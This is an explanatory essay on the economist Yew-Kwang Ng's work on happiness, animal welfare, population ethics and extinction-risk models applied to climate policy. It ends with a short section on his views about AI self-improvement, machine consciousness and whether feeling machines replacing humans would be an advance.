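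Ng would reply that these things matter because of what they do for future happiness and for other people. He imagines a scientist who is miserable almost all her life but makes discoveries that help many others, and a colleague who achieves little and enjoys himself. He says the scientist may reasonably prefer her own life. This explains the value of useful discoveries, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks that understanding the world would have been worth something to her even if it had helped nobody.

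Ng's view has consequences that put many people off, but he accepts them. He has long called for research into stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, which scientists first did in rats in the 1950s. Most pleasures fade with repetition, which stops animals from overeating, for example. Direct stimulation bypasses the nerves that impose this limit, and Ng thinks a safe version could reduce depression and drug use as well as make healthy people happier. It is hard to object to a safe device if pleasure is the only good, so people who find the prospect empty probably value something besides pleasure.

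### Which animals can feel?

If happiness matters wherever it occurs, it matters in other species too. In a 1995 paper, Ng proposed *welfare biology*, the study of living things and their environment with respect to their welfare. He built it around three questions: which species can feel, whether their lives contain more enjoyment than suffering, and how to improve those lives. Ng says the paper seems to have attracted more attention than most of his work in economics.

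He answers the first question with an argument about energy. The human brain makes up 2 or 3 per cent of the body's weight but uses at least a fifth of its energy. Natural selection would have eliminated feelings unless they helped animals survive or reproduce, and they can help only by changing what an animal does. A hand pulls back from a hot stove before its owner is aware of the heat, so fixed reactions do not need feelings, but Ng thinks choices do. An animal that meets another must assess it and decide whether to fight or run, and pleasure and pain push it towards choices that favour survival. He concludes that a species whose behaviour is completely fixed cannot feel.

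This rules out fewer animals than it might seem. Ng cites a 2014 experiment in which crayfish that could not escape a space released a brain chemical associated with worry in humans. The argument gives a reason to think that animals without choices have no feelings. It is less useful for showing which animals do have feelings, because an animal might conceivably make flexible choices without feeling anything.

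### Is there more suffering than enjoyment in nature?

Ng answered in 1995 that suffering probably predominates, for two reasons. The first is that most animals die young in many species. A female may produce hundreds or thousands of young, but if the population is stable, only two on average survive to reproduce. Most of the others starve or are eaten. People in most countries report being happy, but Ng thinks surveys would have given a different result among our ancestors, most of whose children died.

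His second argument was a mathematical model. An animal needs a contrast between the pleasure of success and the pain of failure to motivate it, and both feelings use energy. Evolution should produce the contrast with as little energy as possible, and Ng concluded that total suffering would then exceed total enjoyment. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng reported an error in the model. With the error corrected, either suffering or enjoyment could be greater.

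A simplified version shows why. If nine animals fail for every one that succeeds, pain is needed nine times as often as pleasure, so making failure hurt less and success feel better saves energy. If the energy a feeling uses grows with the square of its intensity, the arrangement that uses the least energy gives the successful animal nine units of pleasure and each of the others one unit of pain, so the totals are equal. If it grows with the cube, the successful animal gets only three units of pleasure, while total pain is still nine units. If it grows more slowly than the square, total pleasure exceeds total pain. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth.

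The correction does not affect the first argument. In the 2022 book, Ng still thinks the balance is probably negative, but he describes the second argument as "still being debated". But many young animals die as eggs or larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything, and a quick death may involve little pain. The total suffering therefore depends on how many can feel when they die and how long they suffer, not only on how many die.

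### Better lives for farm animals

Ng is more confident about what to do for animals under human control. While living in Hong Kong in 1997, he saw fish sellers cut live eels in half and leave them writhing, apparently to attract customers and show that the fish were fresh. When he objected, one seller said that he would suffer too if he could not sell his fish. Ng wrote to several government offices to ask for a ban. A seller who stopped alone might lose customers to the others, but if all of them had to stop, none would be at a disadvantage.

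He applies similar reasoning to chickens. Suppose an egg costs 25 cents to produce in a small cage and 28 cents in a larger one. A farmer who switches alone must charge more than competitors or lose money. If the law makes every farmer switch, the price rises to 28 cents and farmers eventually earn their normal return again. Someone who eats 300 eggs a year pays $9 more. Ng thinks many people would gladly pay to spare the birds, and that people who eat too much meat may benefit from higher prices, as some smokers do from cigarette taxes. He argues that the rest should pay for the harm their food causes, as polluters should. He would help poor consumers through general redistribution rather than by keeping chicken cheap.

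In a recording by Wiblin and Harris, Ng put the human cost of improving chicken farming at "negligible if not zero". That is optimistic for workers who lose their jobs when sales fall, or for farmers who face imports from countries with smaller cages. But Ng's case requires only that the cost per egg be small compared with the benefit to the hen, which is possible. He also thinks eating meat is acceptable if the animals have good lives, since they would not exist if nobody ate them. This assumes that creating a happy animal is good, which many people who want larger cages would dispute.

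Ng believes people have a duty to help wild animals eventually, but he mostly advises waiting until science, wealth and moral concern have advanced much further. He opposes very strict limits on animal experiments because he fears they would slow the science needed to help wild animals. Laboratory animals would therefore suffer now for a benefit that depends on future people learning how to help wild animals and choosing to do so.

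## How did Ng come to write on extinction and the far future?

Ng's 1991 paper on human extinction followed several years of work on growth, population and future generations. In 1986 he published two papers on population policy. That December, while visiting the University of Hong Kong, he gave a talk entitled "Growth or Welfare?", with special reference to the nuclear power station planned for Daya Bay, on the Chinese coast about 50 kilometres from Hong Kong. The Chernobyl explosion in April had set off a large protest campaign in Hong Kong. Ng published his main paper on future generations in 1989 and submitted the extinction paper that November. It lists nuclear power first among the developments that might affect human survival.

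The dates suggest that nuclear risk and population ethics led Ng to write about extinction, but he has not confirmed this. When Wiblin and Harris asked him about the 1991 paper, he explained its argument but not what had prompted it. He said that in his research generally, he follows both his own interest and his sense of what is important for welfare. He also thought that anyone who considers these issues deeply should come to them "reasonably naturally".

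### Does it matter how many people exist?

Most of the welfare that extinction would destroy belongs to people not yet born. Whether this counts as a loss depends on how one values additional lives, a problem the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding ten more people with a welfare of 4, without affecting the first ten, seems no worse. Giving all twenty a welfare of 8 then seems better, since it raises the average from 7 to 8 and removes the inequality. This means that twenty people at 8 are better than ten at 10. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and hoped to find a "Theory X" that avoids it.

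In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), Ng argues that Theory X does not exist, because anyone who accepts both steps must accept the conclusion. He accepts the conclusion himself and thinks impartial comparisons should go by total welfare. He says that people who would lose from a larger population may still favour their own interests, but that this is partiality.

Ng offered a compromise, number-dampened total utility, for those who cannot accept the conclusion. It multiplies average welfare by a weight that grows more slowly than the population. For example, the first person might add 1 to the weight, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, so the weight never exceeds 10.

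| Population | Average welfare | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 65 |
| Ten people at 10 and ten at 1 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 48 |
| Ten people at 10 and one at −10 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 56 |
| Any number of people at 1 | 1 | below 10 | below 10 |

A population at 1 never scores above 10, so the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But it also ranks adding one person in torment above adding ten who are mildly happy. A theorem in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* shows that a large class of similar rules has the same problem. Under a fairly mild condition, any of them that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion will sometimes rank adding people who suffer above adding people with good lives. This supports Ng's case for using the plain total, which is also how he values humanity's future.

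### The 1991 model

In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, Ng (1991) asked how much risk of extinction humanity should accept in return for a benefit such as nuclear power. A very cautious person will accept a small risk if the benefit is large enough, while an extremely cautious person will refuse anything that might reduce the chance of survival. Ng's answer depends on whether humanity's expected welfare is finite.

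To calculate it, he multiplies welfare at each future moment by the probability that humanity survives until then, and adds up the results. Let W be everyone's welfare per year at present, r the yearly risk of extinction and i the yearly growth in welfare. After t years, the probability of survival is e^(−rt) and welfare is We^(it). If r is greater than i, their product shrinks over time, and the sum from now on is:

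Expected welfare = W / (r − i)

If r is not greater than i, the product never shrinks and the sum is infinite. With no growth, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and 10,000 years if the risk is 0.01 per cent.

Suppose a new technology adds a one-time, one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, the expected loss is a hundredth of a year, or less than four days. A useful technology could easily be worth that. But if the future has infinite value, a millionth of it is also infinite, and no finite benefit can justify the risk.

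Caring less about the future does not help, because someone who counts a future person's welfare at a thousandth of their own still faces an infinite loss and has to act as if they cared fully. Ng considered letting such people use the future only as a tie-breaker between options equally good for them. He rejected this because anyone who cares about the future at all would give up some tiny comfort for a big enough gain to it.

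Ng concluded that expected welfare is finite, and that humanity should be very cautious but not extremely cautious. Infinite expected welfare seemed possible at first sight because world population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, while he put the risk of extinction at perhaps 0.01 per cent. But at 1 per cent a year, the population after 20,000 years would be more than 10^86 times larger, and there would not be enough matter within 20,000 light-years to make everyone's bodies. Settlers travelling at the speed of light could reach eight times as much matter in twice the time, but exponential growth eventually outstrips this, however low the rate. Happiness per person has limits too, because a brain can feel only so much. Ng allowed that genetic engineering might raise this limit, even a trillionfold, but beyond some point more happiness would need bigger brains and therefore more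 matter.

This conclusion requires the yearly risk to stay above some minimum. Ng assumed a constant risk because he saw no strong reason to think humanity more vulnerable in one period than another. But by 2018 he accepted that this century and possibly the next are critical. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year for 200 years and 0.001 per cent after that, the future is worth about 82,000 years of present welfare instead of 1,000. If the risk falls towards zero fast enough, expected welfare is infinite even without growth. Giving this even a tiny probability also makes expected welfare infinite, which brings back the original problem.

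A finite total can also be large enough to rule out taking almost any risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent and future yearly welfare is a million times today's, an extra one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss equal to ten years of present welfare.

### Discounting money and discounting welfare

Ng returned to the topic of extinction during the dispute over the Stern Review, a report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern had called for strong and immediate action, and critics such as the economist William Nordhaus replied that he gave too much weight to the distant future. Ng spoke on the subject in Shanghai in June 2008 and submitted a paper the next month.

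Economists usually calculate the consumption discount rate by adding two numbers. The first is the rate at which they discount future welfare. The second is the growth rate of consumption multiplied by a measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern's figures were 0.1 + (1 × 2), or 2.1 per cent a year, and Nordhaus preferred 1.5 + (2 × 2), or 5.5 per cent.

In *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, Ng (2011) agreed with Stern's critics about discounting consumption but with Stern about the need for action. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a million dollars in 200 years is worth about $58 today. This may be reasonable if our descendants are so rich that another dollar hardly matters to them. But their lives will matter as much to them as ours do to us, and the only reason Ng accepts for discounting their welfare is that they may never be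 born. At a rate of 0.01 per cent a year for that uncertainty, a million units of welfare in 200 years count as about 980,000 today.

He illustrated the difference with a simulation of three policies:

| | Business as usual | Moderate cuts | Strong cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in consumption, first century | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Yearly growth in consumption, second century | 1% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
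| Yearly extinction risk after 200 years | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Expected welfare, first 200 years | 203 | 184 | 180 |
| Expected welfare after 200 years | 3,209 | 3,211 | 4,834 |
| Total | 3,412 | 3,396 | 5,014 |

Moderate cuts affect only consumption and come out slightly worse than business as usual, as Stern's critics would expect. Strong cuts come out better because they also lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points a year from the second century onwards. Ng assumed this reduction rather than estimating it, but by his equations, strong cuts would still be better than business as usual if the reduction were only a fortieth as large.

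In a second run, Ng assumed faster growth in welfare and reported that strong cuts nearly tripled the total, from 3,458 to 9,861, but he left the business-as-usual figure for the period after 200 years unchanged. When faster growth is assumed for both policies, his equations give about 5,080 for business as usual and 9,970 for strong cuts, so strong cuts roughly double the total.

Ng also objects that most analysts take the risk of extinction as given. A greater threat of bush fires gives a homeowner less reason to redecorate but more reason to clear the trees around the house. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), he added that a greater danger can sometimes make people less willing to reduce it. The 1991 formula shows how this can happen. Suppose welfare does not grow, natural disasters pose a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, and a policy halves the man-made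 risk. If the man-made risk is 0.001 per cent a year, halving it adds about 430 years of present welfare. At 0.01 per cent it adds about 1,670 years, but at 0.1 per cent only about 760, because the remaining risk is still likely to end humanity fairly soon.

### An infinite value for a dollar

Martin Weitzman, another economist who criticised Stern's discount rate, reached a more drastic result in 2009, which he called the dismal theorem. A dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. If extreme losses are likely enough, the expected value of passing a dollar on to the future can be infinite, and in that case people today should sacrifice everything to prevent a catastrophe.

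Ng argued in his Oxford lecture of February 2018 that no dollar can be worth an infinite amount, because people can enjoy and suffer only so much. The present generation also has to eat for later generations to exist. This argument is more secure than his 1991 argument about an endless future, because it assumes only a limit on what each person can feel.

In the same lecture, Ng supposed that protecting the environment would lower yearly growth in income per person from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent. After 300 years, people would have about 65 times present income instead of 87 times, which is a quarter less, but they would be more likely to exist. Under the utility function in his 2011 paper, losing that income would lower their welfare by only about 0.4 per cent, so the slower path is better for that generation if it raises their chance of existing by more than that.

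Ng would tax emissions to pay for protection. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does over several centuries, but governments know what it costs to prevent or remove a tonne, for example by planting trees. He would charge polluters at least that much, and argues that the revenue would more than cover the right amount of spending on reductions.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

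Stern's uncertainty discount rate of 0.1 per cent implies a 63 per cent chance of extinction within a thousand years. Ng calls this far too high and prefers a rate below 0.01 per cent, which implies a chance of less than 10 per cent. He points out that vertebrate species last two to four million years on average and that humans, by his count, have survived for about half a million. But only a species that has survived can look back on a long history, and humans had no nuclear weapons for most of theirs. Ng acknowledges this selection effect and the dangers of modern technology, but expects people to cope unless they insist on business as usual.

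His figure is therefore a judgement, and it greatly affects the value of reducing extinction risk. With no growth in welfare, cutting the yearly risk from 0.04 to 0.03 per cent adds 833 years of present welfare, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent adds only 111.

Ng's argument also requires that climate change could cause extinction. He describes how melting ice, forest fires and escaping methane could reinforce warming, and how heat could make large areas uninhabitable. He thinks extinction is very unlikely in the near future, but says most people would change flights if there were a 1 per cent chance of a bomb on board. The comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, since changing flights is cheap and removes the danger completely.

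Ng wrote in 2011 that his case does not depend much on population ethics and holds even for someone who cares about average welfare. This is true if one averages welfare within each period and adds up the results. If one averages over everyone who ever lives, extinction is a loss only if future people would have been happier than that average. In 2020, Aurélie Méjean and co-authors examined the question with a climate model that includes extinction, using number-dampened rules of the kind Ng had proposed. A preference for large populations and a low aversion to inequality favoured the most ambitious policy. Aversion to inequality often counted against that policy because people today pay for descendants who will probably be richer, but in some cases it had the opposite effect. Population ethics therefore matters more to the choice of policy than Ng suggested.

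### Ng and effective altruism

Ng told Wiblin and Harris that no economist had tried to rebut his argument about extinction, probably because most had not paid it enough attention. After the 2016 paper, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, congratulated him. It also invited him to a conference, but he thought it was too far to travel.

The Global Priorities Institute, which Ng advised, co-sponsored his 2018 lecture. Its *Our team* page from June 2022 lists him alongside Peter Singer, his co-author on utilitarianism, and John Broome, a philosopher who had commented on the 1991 paper. That paper is almost two decades older than effective altruism, so the movement cannot have prompted it. The movement did give Ng a new audience, and he offered to help it reach Chinese speakers.

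### Artificial intelligence

In 2018 Ng gave priority to climate change over AI, which many effective altruists regard as a leading extinction risk. Cutting emissions would almost certainly do some good even if warming never threatened human survival, whereas regulating AI too early might delay large benefits. He said his knowledge of AI was limited but that, as far as he knew, AI was not close to being able to improve itself. He compared the programs of the time to a hand calculator.

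That comparison is now out of date. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that the software tasks models can complete are rapidly getting longer, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Much of AI research is programming, so this progress is relevant to whether AI could help to improve itself.

Ng's view of the danger depended largely on whether machines can feel anything, which these results do not show. He doubted that an AI could have real goals without a mind, and thought that machine feelings were "at least many centuries" away, if possible at all. He conceded that a machine might pursue a target without feeling anything, as a guided missile does, but he expected people to be able to handle such cases. If they cannot, a machine without feelings could still destroy humanity.

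Ng also asked whether it would be bad if machines with feelings replaced us. He thought it might be an advance, like the evolution of humans from apes, if the machines had much more welfare than humans. This view follows from his belief that only welfare matters, whoever has it.

In *Could artificial intelligence have consciousness?* (2021, included in a 2023 issue of *AI & Society*), Ng became more doubtful that machines could feel. He argued that if the brain produces consciousness by purely physical means, a machine could in principle do the same, but he now thought that the mind is probably not purely physical. He cited patients who remain a single conscious agent after surgeons separate the two halves of their brain, and reports of near-death experiences and memories of past lives. Most scientists do not accept such reports as evidence that the mind can exist without the brain, and the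 surgical cases are compatible with a physical explanation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in his draft book *AI and Consciousness* that nobody knows whether AI systems could be conscious.

Ng concluded that people should worry less about conscious machines and concentrate on making AI cheaper and more useful. But if machines cannot feel, replacing humans with them would be no advance by his own standard, because all human welfare would be lost and the machines would have none to replace it.
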